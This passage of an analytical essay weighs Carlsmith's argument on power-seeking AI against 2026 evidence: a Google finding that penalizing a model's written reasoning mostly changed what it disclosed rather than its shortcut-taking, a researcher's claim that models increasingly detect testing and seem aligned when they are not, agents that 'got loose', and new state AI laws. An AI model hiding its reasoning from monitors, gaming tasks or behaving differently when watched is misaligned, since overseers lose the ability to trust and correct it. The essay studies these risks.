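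Anybody who read only the written reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away. The penalty changed what the model disclosed more than what it did, which supports Carlsmith's prediction about as directly as an experiment of this size could. But taking a shortcut on a task isn't seeking power, and the model may not have intended to deceive anybody. In a small example of correction working, Google noticed what had happened and published it, and it does not deliberately penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

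In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues more broadly that models are becoming so good at recognizing their situation that people are losing the ability to test how models behave when they think nobody is watching. The researcher expects that models will increasingly seem aligned when they aren't. The researcher welcomes proposals for outside oversight and international coordination but thinks that developing AI more slowly would not be enough.

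If that is right, the clumsy agents of 2026 may be the clearest warnings anyone gets. Carlsmith also suggested in 2021 that warnings might become rarer as systems improved. The evidence mostly affects steps 3 and 4, but it also bears on step 5 because people responding to a disaster would need to know which of their other systems they could still trust.

### Laws so far

Carlsmith thought that failures would bring recalls, laws and treaties, some of them inadequate. Three American states now have laws aimed at the developers of the most advanced AI, according to a November 2026 summary by the news site The Paypers. California's, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to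 report such incidents. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028.

Such laws would help people notice misaligned power-seeking, but correcting it also requires action. The laws mainly require companies to publish, report and submit to audits, and do little to stop them from deploying a system. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is no more than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law covers. California's law was in force before the agents got loose, so it shows that legislators can act on warnings of a danger, but not how they respond to harm.

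A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 goes much further. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Reason magazine reported in November that Casar wanted the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. In 2021 Carlsmith thought a worldwide ban on some systems would become possible only after a frightening failure. Members of Congress have now proposed a national ban after incidents that did a tiny fraction of a trillion dollars of damage. This is a reason to lower the estimated probability of escalation slightly, but a weak one, because the bill has not passed and a ban in one country would not bind its rivals.

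The state laws are even weaker evidence about step 5. If they work, they will mostly prevent disasters, and a trillion-dollar failure despite them would mean that they had not been enough. Anyone encouraged by these laws should therefore lower their estimate of step 4 and leave step 5 roughly where it was.
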